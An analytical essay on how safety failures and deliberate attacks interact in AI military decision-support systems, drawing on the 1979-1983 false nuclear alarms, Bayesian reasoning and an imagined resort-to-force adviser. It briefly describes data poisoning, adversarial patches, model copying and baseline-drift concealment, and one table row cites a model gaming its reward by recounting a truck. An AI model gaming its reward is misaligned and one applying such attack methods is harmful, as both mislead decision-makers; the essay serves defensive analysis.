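# How safety failures and security threats interact in AI-enabled military decision support

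## Safety, security and decision support before the use of force

AI-enabled military decision support uses artificial intelligence to collect and analyse data and to give officers, officials or political leaders assessments, predictions or recommendations, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use it to help with tasks ranging from routine logistics to choosing what to strike. Its advice can be wrong because the system failed on its own, which is a safety problem, or because an adversary caused the error, which is a security problem. The person who has to act on the advice often cannot tell which has happened.

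### What a decision-support system does

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, defines decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. These systems predate the current wave of AI, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the very simple example of a program that uses an aircraft's fuel level and speed to calculate how far it can fly. A person wrote the formula, anyone can check it by hand, and the same input always yields the same answer.

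Other systems learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote. Developers supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model then gives a probability that an object is a missile, based on how closely the object resembles the training examples labelled "missile".

Suppose a drone films a vehicle on a road. In an example from the ICRC, simpler software only identifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle. More ambitious software also predicts, with 85 per cent confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. Each step relies on the one before it, so an error in the classification carries through to the prediction and the recommendation. The officer who receives the recommendation may see little else. Arthur Holland Michel, whose study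 the ICRC commissioned, warns that merging these steps can leave a person with nothing to do but approve or reject a plan.

Higher up the chain of command, the data are more varied and the output is more often prose. Wood and colleagues describe systems that draw on satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals, telephone calls and social media posts. Language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, can then turn the results into a briefing, so a minister may read a single paragraph based on several thousand sensor readings.

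A decision-support system can produce a misinformed output even when every program in the chain runs as designed. Such an output is an assessment or recommendation that is wrong because of stale, missing, mislabelled or unsuitable data. Opacity and automation bias both make people less likely to catch it. Opacity is the inability of users or owners to see how a system reached its output or what is happening inside it. It makes errors hard to trace, especially for someone who has only minutes to decide. Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. An operator may overlook a problem because no alarm sounded, or may follow a mistaken recommendation.

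Policy has lagged behind these tools, at least in the United States. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to an assumption that advice leaves human judgement intact.

### Starting a war and fighting one

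The resort to force is a state's decision on whether and when to start a war or another armed action, and the conduct of war is how the state then fights. The United Nations Charter prohibits the resort to force, with explicit exceptions, while international humanitarian law governs conduct. Most public argument about military AI concerns conduct, as do the best-known tools, including the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes that system's use in the Iran war of 2026.

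*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter the earlier decision whether to use force. The first is automated self-defence, which could start hostilities that no leader chose, for example if a system responds to a cyberattack by itself or uncrewed underwater vehicles react to each other. The second is decision support, in which people still make the final decision.

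Writing in January 2026, Erskine and Miller said that AI currently contributes to the resort to force indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They mention reported trials of software that anticipates an adversary's attacks, and think more direct uses are "imminent and inevitable". Assaad and Williams (2026) also knew of no direct use, so they worked with an imaginary system in *Technology and tactics*.

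A newer case became public in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a false intelligence report that was prepared with AI and circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces began planning to intercept the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

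The evidence for this is credible but limited. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and attributes the misidentification of the cargo to an analyst, so the error was at least partly human. Still, boarding the ship would have been an armed action against a nuclear power with which the United States was not at war. The episode closely fits the indirect route, because AI helped write the intelligence and people drew the operational conclusion. There is no known case of an AI system directly advising a government on whether to go to war.

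Use of the indirect route is probably growing. A June 2026 presidential memo pushed US national security agencies to move faster on AI and directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build close relationships with the leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Safety and security

Assaad and Williams use the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of safety as "the freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes", and they count an unnecessary resort to force among those outcomes. This definition covers harm from any cause, so it includes a war that begins over forged data as well as one that begins over a faulty sensor. In practice, though, engineers mostly use "safety" to mean freedom from unintended harm, and that narrower sense is the useful one when comparing safety with security.

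Security means protecting a system from people who try to manipulate, disable, steal or spy on it. It differs from national security, which means protecting a state. A government can buy a system for national security reasons and still leave its software easy to attack.

Intent usually distinguishes safety failures from security failures. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats safety failures as unintentional and security failures as the result of deliberate attack. She also quotes a paper that the State of Palestine submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, in which safety concerns a system's internal functioning and security concerns threats from outside. A failure caused by a snowstorm would be a safety failure under the first definition, because nobody intended it, but a security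 failure under the second, because the cause is outside the system.

Safety and security failures differ in their cause, but the user sees only the output. For example, a model that recognises ships in aerial images may miss one because of unfamiliar weather, or because the crew has painted a pattern on the deck to confuse it. Researchers have managed something similar with military aircraft, though they only added patches to images and did not test them on a real plane. The cause may also lie in the training data. A tired contractor may have mislabelled the images by mistake, or an intruder may have changed the labels months earlier. The intruder's method is called data poisoning, which means deliberately tampering with training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In all of these cases, the screen shows no ship. Holland Michel makes the general point that attacks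 on learning systems often produce errors that operators cannot detect.

After a decision-support system fails, it matters a great deal whether the cause was an ordinary fault or an attack. An ordinary fault tends to recur under the same conditions, and better data may fix it. An adversary chooses when to attack and can change methods after the repair. The cause also matters politically for a government in a crisis, because tampering by another state is itself a hostile act, and a leader who wrongly suspects it has a new grievance.

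### The UNIDIR taxonomy

Puscas wrote her taxonomy as groundwork for confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust and avoid escalation. One half of the taxonomy covers risks of the technology, and the other covers risks to global security that follow from its use.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks of the technology** | | |
| Safety | Unintended failures that come from how AI systems learn and work | A model with a reward for detecting trucks circles one truck and counts it repeatedly |
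| Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | An attacker copies a model by querying it, poisons its data, or slows it with inputs that exhaust the hardware |
| Human-machine interaction | Misplaced trust, confusing displays, poor training | An operator approves a wrong recommendation out of automation bias |
| **Risks to global security** | | |
| Miscalculation | Decisions that rest on a wrong reading of an adversary or a situation | A flawed AI summary of intelligence misleads a leader |
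| Escalation | Growth of a conflict in scope or intensity, intended or not | A warning system misreads human actions as preparation for attack |
| Proliferation | The spread of weapons, and of AI itself | Drug-discovery software yields designs for toxic molecules |

Miscalculation and escalation are the categories that matter most for decisions on the resort to force. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows through error or misreading, without either side intending it. Puscas uses the term more narrowly, for a deliberate act that one side considers harmless and the other considers grave, and she classifies accidents separately. In a crisis, such acts and accidents can be hard to tell apart.

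Puscas argues that the categories overlap, and one of her examples supports this more strongly than she acknowledges. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing, and they lacked proper training. Puscas attributes the deaths to this combination and says that the system itself did not fail. But she also reports that training had already revealed that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and that nobody corrected the problem. The case therefore appears to involve both a safety fault and a human-machine fault.

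Much of the rest of the taxonomy rests on invented scenarios. Puscas acknowledges that the worst cases remain partly speculative. She also notes, as evidence against them, that leaders have usually looked for a way out when tensions ran high and that accidental wars have been rare. But a later case supports her chapter on miscalculation, which includes a suggestion from an interview with Erik Lin-Greenberg that intelligence reports for senior leaders may need to disclose whether AI wrote them. The false report about the Chinese ship, three years later, was the kind of document she had in mind.

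### How the two problems meet

Puscas observes that many safety failures, though unintended, create an opportunity for someone to compromise a system further. An attacker may not need to break into the system. If a model misses ships in a certain light, an enemy who learns of the weakness can sail in that light to avoid detection.

A fault can also provoke a crisis without an attacker. In one of Puscas's scenarios, a reconnaissance drone is tracking movement near a contested border at a time of high tension. Its navigation model fails over a confusing landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace. The neighbour cannot tell from the drone's path that a software error was the cause, so it sees a provocation or an attack and may respond at once.

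An attack can also cause what looks like an ordinary fault. Puscas imagines a third party who gains access to a targeting model and changes which objects count as "enemy". The system then classifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and the operators, working fast, approve the strikes. An investigator who found only the misclassification might order better training data without removing the intruder's access. Developers often adapt models that other companies have trained or build on public data, and an attacker can tamper with either long before the military uses the system.

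Measures taken for security can harm safety, and vice versa. Developers can defend a model by training it on examples of a known attack, but the model may then fit that attack too closely and cope less well with others. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what an outsider can learn about individual records in a model's data, reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. A more secure system may therefore give worse advice. The ICRC recommends that users be able to check an output against another source of information. This helps with safety, but every additional source that feeds a system also gives attackers another channel to try.

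These conflicts arise between particular techniques, but when engineering discipline as a whole weakens, safety and security seem more likely to decline together. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has weakened long-established safety-engineering principles, and that dropping basic evaluation of military AI endangers the safety and security of both soldiers and civilians. Without that evaluation, there is no assurance, meaning evidence and argument, checked before and during use, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated purpose. Assurance is hard to obtain even for those who want it. Armed forces normally test a system during development and again when it is mature, and Puscas notes that this sequence does not suit software that keeps learning after it enters service.

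## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

False computer warnings of nuclear attack reached American and Soviet officers several times between 1979 and 1983. These were safety failures, and there is no sign that an adversary caused them. Both countries' systems followed rules written by people and did not learn from data, so they were not AI in the modern sense. Declassified records of the American incidents show, almost minute by minute, how trained people treated a wrong output when they had very little time to check it.

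The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars to track the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this pairing as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian command under a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. All three also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. An intercontinental missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine's missile could arrive sooner.

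When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, was routine. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened, would have brought in the president.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

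On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing software on its live warning computers, and a simulated attack from the test passed into the regular display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, gives this account and corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

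The same attack appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which the White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately see that the display was false, so they began the checks they would make for a real attack, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the sensors did not support the display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

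NORAD nevertheless launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's memo is the contemporary record, but he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president. The timing he gave is also hard to reconcile with the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, according to which NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens.

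NORAD officials had seen the danger of testing on a live system and asked for a separate computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the incident, the Air Force built a test facility away from the mountain. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The false alarm also caused diplomatic friction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

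### June 1980: a faulty chip

On 28 May 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared after about six seconds, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The serious incident came six days later, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs it from records that disagree in places.

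| Time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | The crews receive an order that probably told them to shut down the engines but stay aboard |
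| 2:31 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
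| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

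It is harder to explain why the alert then lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, because NORAD had already given its answer more than once and the conference set off new actions, including the Pacific Command's take-off. He thinks the officers kept following their checklists because the checklists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted.

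This was probably also the night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, nearly woke the president. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, recalled in a memoir that Odom phoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, which is consistent with Gates's statement that exercise tapes caused the false alarm. Kimball places them in June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. timing much better.

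Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages. The explanation is convincing but incomplete. Podvig points out that stray twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May, and Brown later told a surprised Carter that testers could not make the chip fail again.

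The false warning recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. Engineers had already changed the software to catch a repeat, but Brown admitted in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the change did not immediately identify the error. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD and the Pentagon resolved the warning in about four minutes, while the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

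NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, added software to check outgoing messages for errors, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. The Strategic Air Command also changed the procedure for its duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he would now first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

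### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow. Relations with the West were very tense, and the satellites had entered service only that year.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely cause. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, where it would have resembled a rocket's exhaust. The explanation rests on orbital geometry and an assumption about the weather,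 and its proponents call it a guess.

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability marked "highest". The system then reported four more launches. He had no fixed time limit, but he knew that every second of delay would shorten his leaders' time to respond. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues with added material, puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. He reported a malfunction to his superiors and waited. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

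He had much less to go on than the Americans. Other specialists at the centre told him that they had registered no missiles, although his instructions gave priority to the computer. Ground radars could not yet help, because they gave about 15 minutes' warning, against 30 for the satellites, and a real attack would not have reached their field of view when he decided. He relied largely on a general belief that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was also suspicious that the signal had passed nearly thirty levels of automatic checks so easily. He later put the odds at 50-50.

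Soviet investigators questioned his conduct, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit so that its warning system could see the American missile fields from two angles, with at least one free of reflections.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the BBC, Soviet protocol called for retaliation, which suggests that his decision was the last safeguard against a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a more cautious procedure. An alarm would go to the General Staff, which would then consult the political leadership. The leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch technically possible, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig's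 account is more detailed and more persuasive, though he acknowledges that Soviet documents on such accidents are virtually nonexistent.

### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's odds may sound too low for an alert marked with the highest reliability. In fact, even a very good warning system will usually be wrong when it reports something very rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

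P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The left-hand side is the probability of an attack, given that the alarm has sounded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100 million such days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

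If an adversary can also trigger the alarm on 1 day in 100, there are about a million more false alarms, and the chance that any one alarm is real falls to about 0.09 per cent.

An adversary might prefer to hide an attack. The original system would miss 10 of the 1,000 attacks, so the chance of attack on a day without an alarm is about 1 in 10 million. If the adversary can suppress half of the true detections, the system misses 505 attacks. The chance of attack on a day without an alarm then rises to about 1 in 200,000, roughly fifty times higher.

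| Situation | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults only | about 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Adversary triggers false alarms | about 0.09% | 1 in 10 million |
| Adversary suppresses half of detections | about 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 |

Faults and interference therefore both affect how often the system gives a false alarm and how often it misses an attack. If an adversary is interfering, a leader who has estimated only the faults will put too much trust in both an alarm and the absence of one. Even faults are hard to estimate. NORAD told the senators that its equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Records would be a poor guide to interference anyway, because an adversary chooses when it happens.

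In 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if "stray and erroneous data" had come first. Podvig reads this as a worry about what people would now call a cyberattack. He adds that officers who have learned to expect one may judge an ordinary fault differently.

The probability of attack before the alarm also matters. If the political situation is so bad that the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises that chance to about 50 per cent.

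A second, independent source of evidence helps greatly. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates but works by different physics. The chance of attack is about 91 per cent if both sensors give an alarm, and about 1 in 10,000 if only the first does. American officers reasoned roughly this way in 1979 and 1980, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* describes the American satellites' most important function to date as providing reassurance that no missiles have been launched. But sources that share a component are not independent. In November 1979 several command posts saw the same apparent attack, and their agreement was worthless as evidence because the picture had come from one computer. An adversary able to tamper with that computer could have put the same false attack on every screen.

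### False alarms and missed attacks

Engineers can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, such as a brighter flash or a longer track. With the same sensors, however, the system will then miss more real attacks. Hart and Goldwater described the balance as "a continuing problem", because natural heat sources can resemble a missile and the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch.

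The US military chose a sensitive warning system and accepted that it would produce false alarms. In 1979 its officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They convened four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Two were for the false alarms of November and June, one was for a Soviet training exercise with real missiles, and one was for a radar's misreading of an old rocket body on 3 October 1979. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom telling Brzezinski that he was left that night to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

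Requiring two sensors to agree involves the same trade-off. In the example above, such a rule would cut false alarms from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but it would roughly double the share of missed attacks, from 1 to 2 per cent. That looks like an excellent trade-off if ordinary faults are the only concern, but the rule may protect poorly against an adversary, who would need to blind only one of the two sensors to silence the alarm. If either sensor alone could raise the alarm, blinding one would achieve little, but deceiving one would be enough to cause a false alert.

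Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can ease the trade-off. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines on a weak warning because aircraft on the ground had only minutes to escape and the crews could switch the engines off again. But the other side might not see this step as harmless. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers could detect an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

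### Safeguards or luck

Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed" in the first incident, because redundant sources of warning had allowed people to override the computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had failed, people had corrected the error, and the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

Their reasoning resembles high-reliability theory, a school of thought about organisations that run dangerous technology. Its proponents argue that even when parts fail, a well-run organisation can prevent errors from becoming disasters through backup systems, constant training and learning from mistakes. The American incidents support this view, since officers had independent data, used it within minutes and took no irreversible step.

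Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this view in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He treated the false warnings as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems because their parts interact in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argued that defence officials failed to learn because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault.

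The coincidence Sagan feared was plausible. In the Soviet exercise of March 1980, eleven weeks before the June alarm, one missile initially appeared to be heading towards the United States. The June fault also supports his point about complexity, because it entered through a message meant to check that the system worked. The record on learning is mixed. NORAD repaired both known faults, but Congress's auditors testified in 1985 that false events had continued. They also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents, a much more worrying assessment than the senators' (GAO, 1985).

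Defenders of the safeguards claim that people will catch the errors, so continuing false alarms do not prove them wrong. But Podvig doubts that human involvement, which several governments now promise for nuclear decisions, guarantees much. In June 1980 the officers had direct sensor data showing no attack and still gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers. He suspects that a sophisticated AI assessment would be harder to dismiss, particularly if NORAD could not explain how the software had produced it.

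The outcomes alone cannot settle the dispute, because there are too few of them. If each of the four main alarms (in November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980, and in September 1983) had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 81 per cent chance of all four ending safely. The details of each case are more informative. The case for the safeguards is strongest in the American incidents, where independent sensors contradicted the display and the two countries, though on poor terms, were not on the verge of war. In 1983 tension was higher and Petrov had weaker evidence. He thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack in his place.

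## A hypothetical AI adviser on going to war

The warning systems of 1979 to 1983 counted missiles, and people had to work out what the count meant. Assaad and Williams imagine a system that would assess how threatening a situation is and suggest how to use force. They drew on Petrov's false alarm, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has used to identify people in Gaza as targets. Their example is detailed enough to show how a single error could reach a head of government, but because the system is imaginary, it cannot be used to estimate how often such advice would fail.

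### The imagined system

The system has three sets of models. The names in this table are for convenience and do not come from the article.

| Models | Data they use | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor models | Sensor networks that can pick up missile launches, weapons fire or heavier traffic on strategic routes | Departures from peacetime conditions |
| Outlier models | Intelligence, media reports, policy briefs and transcripts of communications | Items that do not fit the usual pattern |
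| Strategy models | The threat analysis, plus data on geography, military resources and the adversary's movements | Suggested strategies for using force |

The sensor models learn from examples that people have labelled. The outlier models use no labels and flag whatever differs from the rest, whether it is important or merely odd. The results from both go into a threat analysis, which the leader receives directly. The strategy models also use this analysis, so it reaches the leader a second time as the basis for the recommendations. The leader can ignore the system and also has human advisers.

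Assaad and Williams are particularly worried about the data on the adversary's movements. In their scenario, people collected and labelled the training data for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime, but a leader would need the model most when the adversary had stopped behaving as it does in peacetime.

### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams argue that AI complicates the decision to use force in three ways, and they link each to a particular harm.

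Interactive complexity comes from how a system's parts depend on each other. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. The article also describes nonlinear complexity, in which an effect may be far from its cause or out of proportion to it. The resulting harm is a misinformed decision. For example, the system might wrongly predict where an adversary's forces are and where they will go next, and a leader might then order an unnecessary and ineffective attack. The danger is greatest in what strategists call the grey zone, where states coerce each other by means that would not normally bring a military response. Someone who labels pictures of lorries for a mapping company has no reason to record whether the lorries are a political signal, so the labels may lack that information.

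Software complexity arises because the models learn from data and give probabilistic answers. Users cannot fully predict the outputs or trace how the models produced them, a harm the article calls a loss of knowledge. A leader who receives a surprising assessment may be unable to tell an error from a rare but correct finding. Some leaders will trust the system too much and others too little. People usually learn how far to trust a machine by practising with it in realistic conditions, which leaders cannot do for a decision to start a war.

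The article illustrates this point with the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov, who was aboard a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis while American depth charges exploded around it. According to the article, if he had interpreted events differently, the submarine would have fired a nuclear torpedo and nuclear war would have followed. Nobody can know that, and no computer was involved, but the incident shows how much can depend on whether one person questions another's reading of events.

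The speed and scale of AI create dynamic complexity, and the associated harm is an assessment that mixes data of different ages and from different places. Sensors report at different intervals, and human reporting adds unpredictable delays, so one assessment might combine a radar reading from a minute ago with a transcript from last week. Technology companies also send much of their labelling work to Kenya, India and the Philippines, where labellers may know little about the region in the pictures.

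These three harms are easier to understand as parts of one process. Old or unsuitable data cause an error, the loss of knowledge makes the error hard to catch, and the result is a misinformed decision.

### How a fault could reach the leader

This invented example fits the design in the article. Roadside sensors near a neighbouring country's border normally count 400 lorries a day. Their communications link fails for two days. When it recovers, the sensors send all their data at once, and the software records when the data arrived instead of when the sensors collected them. The system shows 1,200 lorries in one day, so the sensor models flag a military build-up.

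An intelligence analyst sees the alert and writes a memo about unusual traffic. The outlier models search the memo along with other material and flag it because nothing similar has appeared for months. The threat analysis now contains two warnings, one from sensors and one from intelligence, but both come from the same broken link.

Suppose the chance of the neighbour preparing an attack was 1 in 100 beforehand. Suppose also that each set of models gives a warning in 90 per cent of cases when an attack is coming and in 5 per cent of cases when none is. By Bayes' rule, one warning raises the chance of an attack to about 15 per cent, and two independent warnings raise it to about 77 per cent. Here the second warning only repeats the first, so the chance is still about 15 per cent, but software that treats the warnings as independent will report 77 per cent.

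The strategy models take this threat level as given. In the civilian data, lorries on this road usually stop at a certain depot for two days, so the models place the supposed enemy forces there and suggest a strike within 48 hours. The leader receives a one-page summary with a high threat level and a deadline. The deadline is as false as the build-up, but it discourages anyone from taking time to check. The human advisers may agree with the summary, but if they have read the same threat analysis, their agreement adds very little evidence that it is right.

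An engineer could find this fault quickly by comparing the collection times with the arrival times, but only if the sensors had recorded both and someone asked for the comparison.

### How a deception could take the same route

Assaad and Williams do not trace an attack through their system, so this example is also invented. A third government wants the two neighbours to fight. It arranges for extra lorries to use the road and for false stories about mobilisation to appear in the local media, neither of which requires breaking into a computer.

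The sensors count the lorries correctly, and the sensor models flag the increase. The outlier models flag the news stories as unusual. The threat analysis again contains two warnings, but this time they came through separate channels, so a check for shared data would find nothing wrong. The strategy models then suggest the same strike on the depot.

The leader could receive the same summary in both cases but would need different checks to expose the errors. Comparing the recorded times would reveal the fault but not the deception. Another intelligence source would probably help with the fault, but the hostile government might have prepared false evidence for that source too. A phone call to the neighbour could help in both cases if the leader was willing to believe the answer.

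A government that learned how the software handled late data could also produce the false build-up deliberately by interrupting the link for two days.

An adversary could also use the system's reliance on a peacetime baseline to hide an attack. If the neighbour really were preparing one, it could increase the traffic gradually over a year. A system that kept learning from new data would come to treat the heavier traffic as normal.

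### The missing adversary

Assaad and Williams conclude that decision support for the resort to force highlights the interaction of safety and security, but they say very little about that interaction. They mention possible vulnerabilities in sensors and data streams in passing, and they recommend that a safety assessment also consider security, trust and liability. Their definition of safety is broad enough to include harm from an attack, but they analyse only unintended harm.

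A fuller analysis would ask who can influence each source of data, what those people want and how much they know about the system. The answers would affect the article's proposals, which include a formal safety review and possibly an independent regulator. Past failures would help reviewers anticipate ordinary faults much more than an adversary's actions. The advice on trust would also change, because an adversary might first interfere with a system during a crisis, after years of good performance had given users sound reasons to trust it.

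Others in the same research project did consider attacks. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's collection of the project's policy briefs, includes one by the law professor Ashley Deeks that lists data poisoning and poor training as possible causes of mistaken uses of force. The brief summarising the article on the imagined system says the article discusses "safety, trust and liability", which describes it more accurately than its own conclusion does.

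### Are more intelligent systems less understood?

According to Assaad and Williams, people know less about how a system produces its outputs as the system becomes more intelligent. This is true when comparing a handwritten formula for an aircraft's range with a large neural network, but it is doubtful as a general rule. NORAD's equipment in 1980 had no intelligence, and its staff still could not see the messages it was sending. Even a small, inaccurate neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that mean little to people, so some of the opacity comes from the method rather than the level of ability. Secrecy also contributes, because a company may understand its product fairly well but tell its military customers very little.

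Users can also check some outputs without knowing how the software produced them. If a system reports that a brigade has moved and cites the satellite image it relied on, an analyst can look at the image. FAS (2025), a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, says that presenters were less concerned about outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs meant to support a rapid decision. But a leader considering war may have little time, and the most important question is often what the adversary intends, which a satellite image cannot settle.

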